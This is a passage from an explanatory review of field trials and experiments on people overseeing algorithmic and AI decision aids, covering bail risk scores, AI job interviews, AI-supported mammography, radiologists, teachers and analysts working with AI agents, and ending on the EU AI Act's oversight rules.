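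When the policy began, decisions not to require money became about 50% more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the change for high-risk defendants. If an algorithm affected judges only by informing them, the recommendation should have made no difference. Albright also compared people just below and just above the boundary between moderate and high risk. Because other things also differed at this boundary, she measured how much the gap between the two groups changed when the policy began. By this measure, decisions not to require money increased by about 40% for those just below the boundary.

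These figures are too high as estimates of the recommendation's effect, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the ratings by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. She found that they had used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Lenient decisions also became about 15 percentage points more common for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have identified as low-risk without an algorithm.

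Albright suggests that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone on her own and he commits a serious crime, the public may hold her responsible. If she followed an official recommendation, some of the blame falls on the people who designed it. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since the study did not observe how anyone assigned blame. Judges may also have treated the recommendation as the new standard practice. The study measured how lenient judges were, not whether their decisions improved.

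Virginia also introduced a risk score for sex offenders. It could only be used to justify longer sentences, yet sex offenders' sentences became shorter on average. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge more than jailing someone who would not have. Low scores may have made judges more willing to be lenient by giving them a defense if the person reoffended.

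Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that decision aids have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's finding suggests that the effect may depend on what judges receive, because a risk score with a recommended action may change decisions much more than a score alone.

Fear of blame can also make judges stricter. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The algorithm's accuracy presumably did not change during the campaign. Judges may therefore follow a recommendation without checking it, because if they override it they take the whole risk of being wrong.

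## Field trials in courts, hospitals and recruitment

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, let researchers decide at random whether a judge saw a risk assessment in each case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 cases from the trial, about 40% of the total, so its results are not final.

At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. This choice does not fully determine who goes free. Some defendants pay the deposit, and some with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority, such as the immigration service, wants to hold them.

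The risk assessment is the Public Safety Assessment, one of the best known in American courts. It gives a defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and adds a yes-or-no warning about violence. It uses nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the weights seem to come from a standard statistical model, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. A second formula, which accounts for local factors such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct, turns the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

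The same judge decided cases with and without the score. The researchers could calculate the score for every case, even when the judge did not see it. The table, from a longer 2024 draft by Ben-Michael and colleagues, compares the recommendations with the judge's decisions.

| Group | Judge's decision | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score withheld | Signature bond | 510 | 195 |
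| Score withheld | Cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| Score shown | Signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Score shown | Cash bail | 70 | 173 |

Seeing the score had a small effect on the judge's decisions, which matched it in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail hardly changed (25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it) because the judge became slightly stricter in some cases and slightly more lenient in others.

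### Measuring errors that nobody can see

A judge can make two kinds of error here. One is to give a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct, which court records show. The other is to require cash bail from someone who would not have committed misconduct on a signature bond. The selective labels problem arises again with this second error, which nobody can observe because the defendant never got the signature bond.

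Randomisation avoids this problem because it makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, so the same share of each would behave if everyone got a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of the defendants who would behave in one group, fewer of them receive cash bail they did not need. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Per 1,000 cases | Score withheld | Score shown |
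|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then arrested | 150 | 130 |
| Signature bond, not arrested | 600 | 610 |
| Cash bail, would have behaved | Unknown | Unknown, but 10 fewer |

The score prevents 20 errors of the first kind and 10 of the second. The researchers still don't know how many people posted cash bail needlessly in either group, but they know the difference. In symbols, the change in the total cost of errors is

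(*F*₁ − *F*₀) − *ℓ* · (*T*₁ − *T*₀)

*F* is the share of defendants who get a signature bond and commit misconduct, and *T* is the share who get one and commit none. The subscript is 1 when the judge sees the score and 0 otherwise. The weight *ℓ* is how much a needless cash bail counts relative to a missed case of misconduct. With equal weights, the change in errors in the example is (130 − 150) − (610 − 600) = −30, or 30 fewer errors per 1,000 cases when judges see the score.

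This calculation needs fewer assumptions than the leniency methods used in New York. It doesn't matter what the judge knew privately or how she reached her decisions. The calculation does assume that the score affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, which would be false if she told a defendant that a computer had rated him dangerous. It also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't change her decisions in others. A judge who learned from the score which facts matter might use that knowledge in cases where she couldn't see the score, which would hide some of its benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to reduce such problems by analysing only first arrests.

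The score did not clearly improve the judge's decisions. Total errors, missed misconduct and needless cash bail were all about the same with and without it, whether misconduct meant a missed court date, a new arrest or an arrest for a violent crime. The analysis also did not show that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to override.

The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, although the researchers describe these estimates as relatively precise. With about 945 cases in each group, the margin of error for the total error rate is probably about plus or minus 6 or 7 percentage points. A large benefit was unlikely because the score changed so few decisions.

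### Why the score alone has only a range

A judge made the decision in every case, so the researchers had to estimate how the score would have performed alone. When the judge gave a signature bond, the researchers know how the defendant behaved and can check any recommendation against that. This covers the 195 cases in the first group in which the score was stricter than the judge. When the judge imposed cash bail and the score also recommended it, both were right or both were wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison.

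In 89 cases, 9.4% of the group, the judge required cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond. It is unknown whether these defendants would have committed misconduct on a signature bond, so either the judge or the score could have been right in all 89. Because each case can count for or against the score, the difference in error rates could lie anywhere in a range nearly 19 percentage points wide.

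The group of cases in which the judge saw the score helps to narrow the range. She required cash bail against the score's advice in only 7.4% of them, so the records cover the behaviour of more of the people for whom it recommended a signature bond. Because the two groups are alike, the outcomes in one limit what could have happened in the other.

Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score in every case would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions, without clearly reducing missed misconduct. The total error rate would also have been clearly higher for violent arrests, and for new arrests of any kind, though in the latter case only among non-white defendants.

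Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad one error is compared with the other. For new arrests, the judge was clearly better only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed arrest. At lower ratios, the data don't show whether the judge or the score was better. Under the threshold rule that Rambachan applied to New York judges, someone who weighs the errors at 1.78 should require cash bail only when the chance of a new arrest is above 1.78/(1 + 1.78), or 64%. A judge who requires it from a quarter of defendants probably has a lower threshold. So it is unclear whether the judge or the score did better by the standard the judge seems to use.

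The researchers ran the same comparison with Llama 3, a language model from 2024. They asked it to act as a Dane County judge and gave it the facts that the risk assessment uses. Llama 3 also required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, in every group of defendants they examined, without clearly reducing missed misconduct. This is weak evidence about what language models can do, because Llama 3 is far behind current models and had not learned from the outcomes of past cases. The researchers also told it to require cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining that threshold.

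### The clash with New York

The simulations with New York data suggested that an algorithm could greatly improve on judges' decisions. In Dane County, an algorithm did not help the judge and seemed to do worse than the judge when used alone. Its failure to help does not contradict the New York study because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a tool can predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions when they use it as advice. The Dane County judge saw the score and still went against it in about a quarter of cases.

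The score's poor performance on its own is harder to reconcile with the New York results, but the researchers did not compare the score and the judge at equal leniency. The table shows that in cases where the judge did not see the score, the score recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, while the judge required it from 25.2%. In New York, by contrast, Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people in jail constant when they compared missed court dates.

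This difference in strictness is enough to produce most of the extra needless cash bail. About 25% of defendants in the trial were arrested again. If roughly the same share would have been arrested with a signature bond, a formula that predicted perfectly but had to require cash bail from 36.5% of defendants would impose it needlessly on at least 11.5% of all defendants. A perfect formula that required it from 25.2% would make almost no such errors.

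The counts in the table support the same conclusion. The score was stricter than the judge in 195 cases and more lenient in 89. Even if all 89 defendants would have behaved, the score would impose more needless cash bail than the judge unless at least 106 of the 195 (54%) were arrested again. That rearrest rate would be more than twice the average, among people the judge had considered safe enough for a signature bond.

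The comparison is least informative for violent arrests, which happened in about 5% of cases. By this measure, a judge who never required cash bail would be wrong about 5% of the time. The actual judge required it from 25.2% of defendants, so if only 5% would have been arrested for violence, she was wrong at least 20% of the time. The score did even worse because it was stricter than the judge.

A fairer test of prediction would raise the score's cutoff until it recommended cash bail for 25.2% of defendants. The trial's method could give a range for the result, since it works for any rule researchers can apply to the recorded facts. The trial shows that Dane County should not automate its current recommendation, but until someone reports such a test, we can't conclude that the judge ranks defendants better than the score does. The score's strictness may also reflect local policy more than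 prediction, because the county's tolerance for misconduct is built into the second formula.

The quality of the tool is another possible explanation, since the New York model was far more complex than the Public Safety Assessment. The trial didn't include a model of that kind, so it can't test this directly. Other evidence suggests that complexity matters less than this explanation implies. The points formula that Angelova and colleagues studied was also simple, yet it did better than most judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They suggest that its advantages are greatest with complex data such as images, whereas a criminal record contains a few simple facts.

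The trial also took place in only one county. Some judges may be better than the algorithm, as a few in Angelova and colleagues' study seemed to be. That would explain the result without contradicting the New York findings, which were about judges on average, but data from one court can't confirm it. The New York study also looked at who ended up in jail, while the Dane County study looked at who had to post cash bail. So the data support unequal strictness as an explanation for much of the disagreement, but don't show how much the tool and the place contributed.

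Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where the score might be useful. One simple rule would show it to the judge only if it included a violence warning and relatively high ratings for both missing court and a new arrest. This fits Rambachan's finding that New York judges made their clearest mistakes at the extremes of risk. But the rule would reduce the judge's error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

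### An AI interviewer and a human recruiter

In Dane County, the algorithm summarised facts already on record. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI system that collects new information by interviewing job applicants. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month, and staff turnover is high.

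The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. In the first, 40,103 applicants had an interview with an AI voice agent, a language model combined with software that recognises and produces speech. In the second, 13,557 had an interview with a human recruiter. The other 13,396 could choose between the two. The main results compare the first two groups, a total of 53,660 applications.

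The human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer. The AI agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. The AI-interviewed group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In a survey of the company's recruiters, only 15% had predicted more offers after AI interviews, and 61% had thought the interviews would be worse.

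Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to stay for a month. This makes it unlikely that the whole increase in offers came from recruiters being more lenient towards people the AI had interviewed. Leniency should have led to weaker recruits, with a smaller share starting and staying. But staying for a month is a modest test of a worker, and it depends on more than ability. Applicants may also have been more likely to stay if the AI gave them a clearer idea of the job. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

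The researchers think that the AI's main advantage is consistency. The AI covered more topics on average, and 42% of its interviews met their standard for completeness, compared with 39% of interviews by people. Its conversations also had more of the features that predict offers after human interviews, such as more back-and-forth. A company with more than 100 recruiters gets interviews of varying quality, so some of the differences between applicants' results will come from the interviewer. This noise is in the evidence before anyone uses it to make a decision.

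This explanation is less certain because the trial changed both who conducted the interview and whether the interviewer also evaluated it. Recruiters evaluated the interviews they conducted themselves, but they also evaluated the ones the AI conducted. They gave AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores, but when deciding on offers they relied less on those scores and more on the language test. Some of the benefit might therefore come from having someone other than the interviewer evaluate the interview, which a firm could do without AI. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group in which one recruiter evaluated another's interviews.

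Of the applicants who could choose between the AI and a person, 78% chose the AI. They had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* gives convenience, consistency and a perception of fairness as possible reasons for the preference. The AI agent also called applicants who had not chosen in time and asked for their preference, which may have raised the figure.

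In a survey that only 14% of those invited completed, applicants in the two main groups were almost equally likely to recommend the company, although they found the AI less natural to talk to. About 3.3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by people. Of the applicants interviewed by AI, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and the system had technical difficulties in 7% of interviews.

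Applicants might have felt differently if the AI had also made the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes two studies in which applicants rejected by an AI reacted better to the employer if a human manager then reviewed the rejection. Those studies are about how people feel about the process and don't show that the manager's review improved hiring.

The trial can't show that either, since recruiters made all the decisions. It shows that people can make better hiring decisions when an AI collects the evidence, at least for this kind of job. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, presumably because they had not heard them before. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that the technology currently suits jobs with many applicants and structured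 interviews. The paper discloses that he took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended.

### Breast screening with fewer second readings

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two radiologists normally read each one. In a trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to a process supported by AI.

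In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI could not clear a woman by itself.

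An interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that could have been due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports rates of 6.4 and 5.0 for all participants, a statistically significant difference. AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't show how many the radiologists missed, because a woman with a normal result has no further tests that could reveal a cancer. The researchers therefore waited to see who was diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening was due. Doctors call cancers diagnosed in this period interval cancers, and they tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the return visits of untested patients in the same way in their heart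 attack audit.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

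The trial mainly aimed to check that interval cancers did not become much more common when most mammograms had only one reader. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI process met this standard.

The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* described a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but Gommers and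 colleagues present these counts only as descriptive.

There is better evidence that AI support helped radiologists find more cancers. Radiologists with and without AI support had the same rate of false alarms, so the supported group didn't find more cancers just by calling more healthy women back. A difference in strictness therefore doesn't distort this comparison, as it does the one in Dane County.

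The benefit to the women is less clear. With AI support, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have led to a diagnosis within two years. Some might have been found at the next screening, when treatment could be harder, and others might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, screening caught a larger share of invasive cancers, which can spread, but not of cancers still confined to where they began. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

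MASAI also can't show which part of the AI's help mattered. The AI's marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to things they would have missed, or radiologists may have looked harder at mammograms with high scores. In either case, the AI would have given them help that the Dane County judge did not get from her score, which was based on a few facts about age and past offences. This fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's view that machine learning is more useful with images, but the trials differ in too many ways to prove it.

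Every mammogram in MASAI had a human reader, so the trial doesn't show whether that reader was necessary. A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing this because it compared different combinations of readers on the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and that AI alone found about 2% fewer. Both results were within the limits the researchers had set for being no worse than two radiologists. Even in this study, radiologists still discussed the mammograms that the AI flagged before deciding whether to call a woman back.

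## Controlled experiments on people supervising AI

When a bail judge overrides a risk score and jails someone, nobody finds out whether the score was right. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using cases whose answers they already know, or by setting how often the AI is wrong. They can then count how many of the AI's errors a supervisor catches and how many of its correct answers the supervisor wrongly overrides.

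Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's health system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, so the task was close to their normal work. The radiologists used a slider to give the probability that a patient had each condition, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

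The researchers showed the radiologists X-rays alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. In the largest part of the experiment, each radiologist read 15 X-rays under each condition. In another part, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray so that they would forget the earlier reading.

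The AI was a neural network from 2019, trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. The patient's history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, was private information because the AI did not use it.

To define the correct answer, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history. They counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. The results were similar under several other definitions, but those also relied on radiologists' opinions, so the experiment can't detect mistakes that most radiologists share.

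### Counting the same shadow twice

The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did, yet seeing its predictions did not clearly improve their average accuracy. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, giving probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's when they could see them. Seeing the patient's history did help, reducing the average distance between a radiologist's probability and the correct answer by 4%, although some of this gain may have come from reading the same notes as the five specialists.

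The AI's average effect was close to zero because it improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. Seeing the prediction also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but reduced accuracy among those who would have been confident, and usually right, that the condition was absent.

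Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence:

log(her final odds) = *b* · log(*L*) + *d* · log(her odds without the AI)

*L* is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not, given what the radiologist already knows. For a radiologist who combines the evidence correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, she gives the AI too little weight compared with her own evidence, which the researchers call automation neglect. The opposite error is automation bias.

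The radiologists showed automation neglect, meaning they gave the AI's prediction too little weight. This alone could not have made them less accurate, because a radiologist who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. The harm came from treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with the condition, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40%. The AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, is also 40%. It adds no new information, so she should stay at 40%. If she treats the prediction as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again and reaches 80%. If she gives it only half the proper weight, so that *b* is 0.5, she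 multiplies by the square root of six and reaches 62%. Her distrust of the AI reduces her error here, but it wastes useful information when the AI's prediction reflects something she missed.

Radiologists would therefore have to recognise when the AI's prediction contains information they lack. Telling them to trust the AI more, or less, would not solve the problem. The researchers estimate that an ideal combination of the radiologist's information and the AI's would have an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Unless training can correct the errors, they recommend giving most cases either to a radiologist who can't see the prediction or to the AI alone.

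This advice may not apply to other kinds of AI support. The AI in this experiment gave only probabilities. In the MASAI breast screening trial, where radiologists did find more cancers, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image.

### An AI that gets worse

The radiologists worked with an AI whose accuracy stayed the same, but a supervisor may also need to notice when a system stops working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50%, and finally to 0%, so that it was always wrong in the last block.

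The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. When asked directly, 37.5% said so.

The AI was wrong on every case in the last block, and physicians rejected its answer more often than not. It is also unclear how much of the fall in accuracy the bad advice caused, because the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, which may have made the cases harder even for a physician working alone. It is more worrying that few physicians noticed the pattern, because someone who only corrects individual errors is unlikely to report a broken system.

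A common proposal, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. One group of physicians did this, and in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were too few physicians to conclude that answering first does harm, but there was no evidence that it helps.

As Neely notes, 38% of the participants were still in training, the experiment tested a single skill, and most real systems do not fail so abruptly. A gradual decline would probably be even harder to notice.

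### Teachers who let a harsh mark stand

The heart-sound experiment doesn't show whether the physicians would have treated a colleague's bad advice differently. *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The mark was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers and deserved 8, or one and deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI, then asked all of them what mark they would give.

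They measured what they call the grading fairness gap, the distance between the teacher's mark and the deserved one. Despite the name, it measures accuracy and does not compare groups of students. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points.

| Original mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

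After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label when the mark was too harsh. The raw averages in the table differ by only 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, but the margin of error is wide enough to allow for a moderate effect in either direction.

The label mattered less than the presence of a mark. Teachers who thought a harsh mark came from a colleague still gave marks that were on average 1.38 points away from the deserved one, although they had the correct answer in front of them. Some may have had reasons to depart from a simple count of correct answers. Still, much of the apparent deference to AI in other experiments could be a general reluctance to change a figure already on the page.

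Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh marks from the AI because harshness made it seem competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after choosing a mark, and the researchers report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when the mark was harsh. The effect of the label seemed strongest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

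### Analysts who adopted the agent's preferences

The teachers could compare the mark with a correct answer. Much professional work involves choices with no correct answer, and a supervisor can't catch an error if both options are reasonable. In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial of such choices. The participants were 50 professionals who estimate the effects of policies from data. They used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, to find out whether an advice programme for farmers had worked. They then recommended that a fictional farming cooperative either expand the programme or end it.

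Each analyst had to make four decisions about method before making the recommendation. One was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each decision. The agent argued honestly for its option. It had instructions not to falsify data and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

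The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. That option was chosen by a coin flip, so they would have matched it about half the time if they had ignored the agent. Forming an opinion beforehand gave limited protection, since analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other one.

The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations at random. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to choose the one it favoured, but this difference could be due to chance. The options that the agent had favoured in the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation. If it holds up, checking only the final recommendation would be too late, because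 the earlier choices of method have already largely determined it.

More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. So an employer who asked them to justify their work would have learned little about the agent's influence.

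The trial measures influence rather than error, since both options were defensible and an analyst who accepted the agent's choice saved time and did nothing wrong. The analysts spent only about an hour on the task and had little reason to argue about an imaginary cooperative. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. However, the effect on the four decisions is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain it. If many analysts used the same agent, its preferences could push all their work in the same direction, whereas the preferences of independent analysts would vary.

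### Candidates scored by the recruiter's own formula

People can also reject advice that they should accept. The Russian newspaper article *Опыт уступил алгоритму* (Kommersant, 2026) describes an experiment from the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment* in which 261 students and 269 hiring specialists assessed 30 real candidates for a job selling airline tickets. They saw each candidate's scores from a cognitive ability test, a conscientiousness questionnaire and an interview. The researchers compared the participants' predictions with the ratings that managers gave the same candidates three months after hiring them.

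Some participants received advice from an algorithm whose weights they set themselves. They first divided 100 points among the three scores, for example giving 50 to the cognitive test, 20 to the questionnaire and 30 to the interview. The algorithm then calculated a weighted total for each candidate, which participants could accept or replace with their own rating.

The advice made both students and specialists slightly more accurate, even though they often replaced the algorithm's rating. Always accepting the rating would have made them more accurate still. Dawes similarly found that a formula fitted to an admissions committee's judgments did better than the committee, but here people stated the formula themselves. The evidence against the overrides is unusually clear because the participants saw only the three scores, so they had no private information about the candidates that could justify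 departing from the formula.

Kommersant also reports that 71% of the students who received advice were more accurate than the average specialist working alone. If students and specialists were equally good, about half of the students would beat that average without any advice, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The experiment used only 30 candidates, all of whom had already been hired, and relied on managers' opinions of them, so it is better evidence about consistency than about how to find good workers.

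### When a pair does worse than its better member

These results fit a wider pattern in research on people who work with AI. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, summarise two reviews of that research. Hemmer and colleagues (2021) found 53 articles that reported the performance of people alone, the algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16 of them. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

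A person and an AI working together can fail this demanding comparison and still do better than the person alone. A hospital that would otherwise have no AI might welcome that result. But for a hospital deciding whether a person should check an AI that already works well, the right comparison is between the pair and the AI alone.

Arithmetic shows why good supervision becomes harder as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of an AI's errors and wrongly changes 10% of its correct answers. The table shows the results for 100 cases with a weaker and a stronger AI.

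| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the AI | 60 | 90 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 24 | 6 |
| Correct answers the reviewer spoils | 6 | 9 |
| Correct answers after review | 78 | 87 |

The same reviewer improves the weaker AI's results and makes the stronger AI's results worse. If she corrects a share *c* of errors and spoils a share *s* of correct answers, she helps only when the AI's accuracy is below

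*c* / (*c* + *s*)

For this reviewer, the limit is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. To improve an AI that is right 99% of the time, she would have to change fewer than one in 160 of its correct answers to wrong ones. The AI in the heart-sound experiment seems to have been above the physicians' limit at the start, since they were right about 81% of the time with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

A person and an algorithm together can still do better than either alone. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which people made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants, with advice from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed to influence people mainly when they were uncertain. People who used it did better than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone. This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the AI helped radiologists who would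 otherwise have been unsure. The experiment also suggests that some of the failures in the reviews come from how designers present advice, not from a fixed limit on what people can do with it.

### Stakes, experience and feedback

A participant's careless mistake in an experiment harms nobody. In the Greek study, the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, which is a weak reason to check a student's work carefully. Teachers might take more care over a real student's mark.

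But low stakes probably do not explain everything. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, and the offer made no clear difference to the results. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays to diagnose the patients. Higher stakes can even increase deference, as they seem to have among bail judges facing re-election.

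Experience may protect people from some errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI that identified skin conditions and explained its reasoning. The explanations improved accuracy among people without medical training by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians did not show this pattern. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent for a data science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts tended to leave more of it unfinished so they could check the agent's work.

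Twenty people are too few to settle the matter, and the experienced analysts in Anthropic's trial still followed the agent. Expertise may help people spot a wrong answer without helping them resist a reasonable argument. Experience with a particular system could matter separately. A doctor who has used a tool for a year may have learned where it fails, but participants in a short experiment have little chance to learn this.

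She can learn this only if she finds out when the tool was wrong. Feedback also seemed to matter in the experiments that compared lay people with COMPAS. Many people who supervise AI at work get little feedback. A recruiter who rejects an applicant against an algorithm's advice doesn't see how that applicant would have performed, which is the selective labels problem, and a radiologist who reads scans remotely may not hear what happened to the patient. Years of experience with an AI may therefore teach people in such jobs little about when to overrule it.

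## Should a human keep the final say?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly decided that a person should stay involved when an algorithm helps decide who goes to jail or gets a job. Their rules differ on when that person acts and what they have to do.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Employment* lists tools that select or rank job applicants as high-risk, and its *Administration of justice and democratic processes* adds tools that assist judicial authorities. Having an employee approve every result doesn't take a system out of this class. According to datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, draft Commission guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a factor in classifying them.

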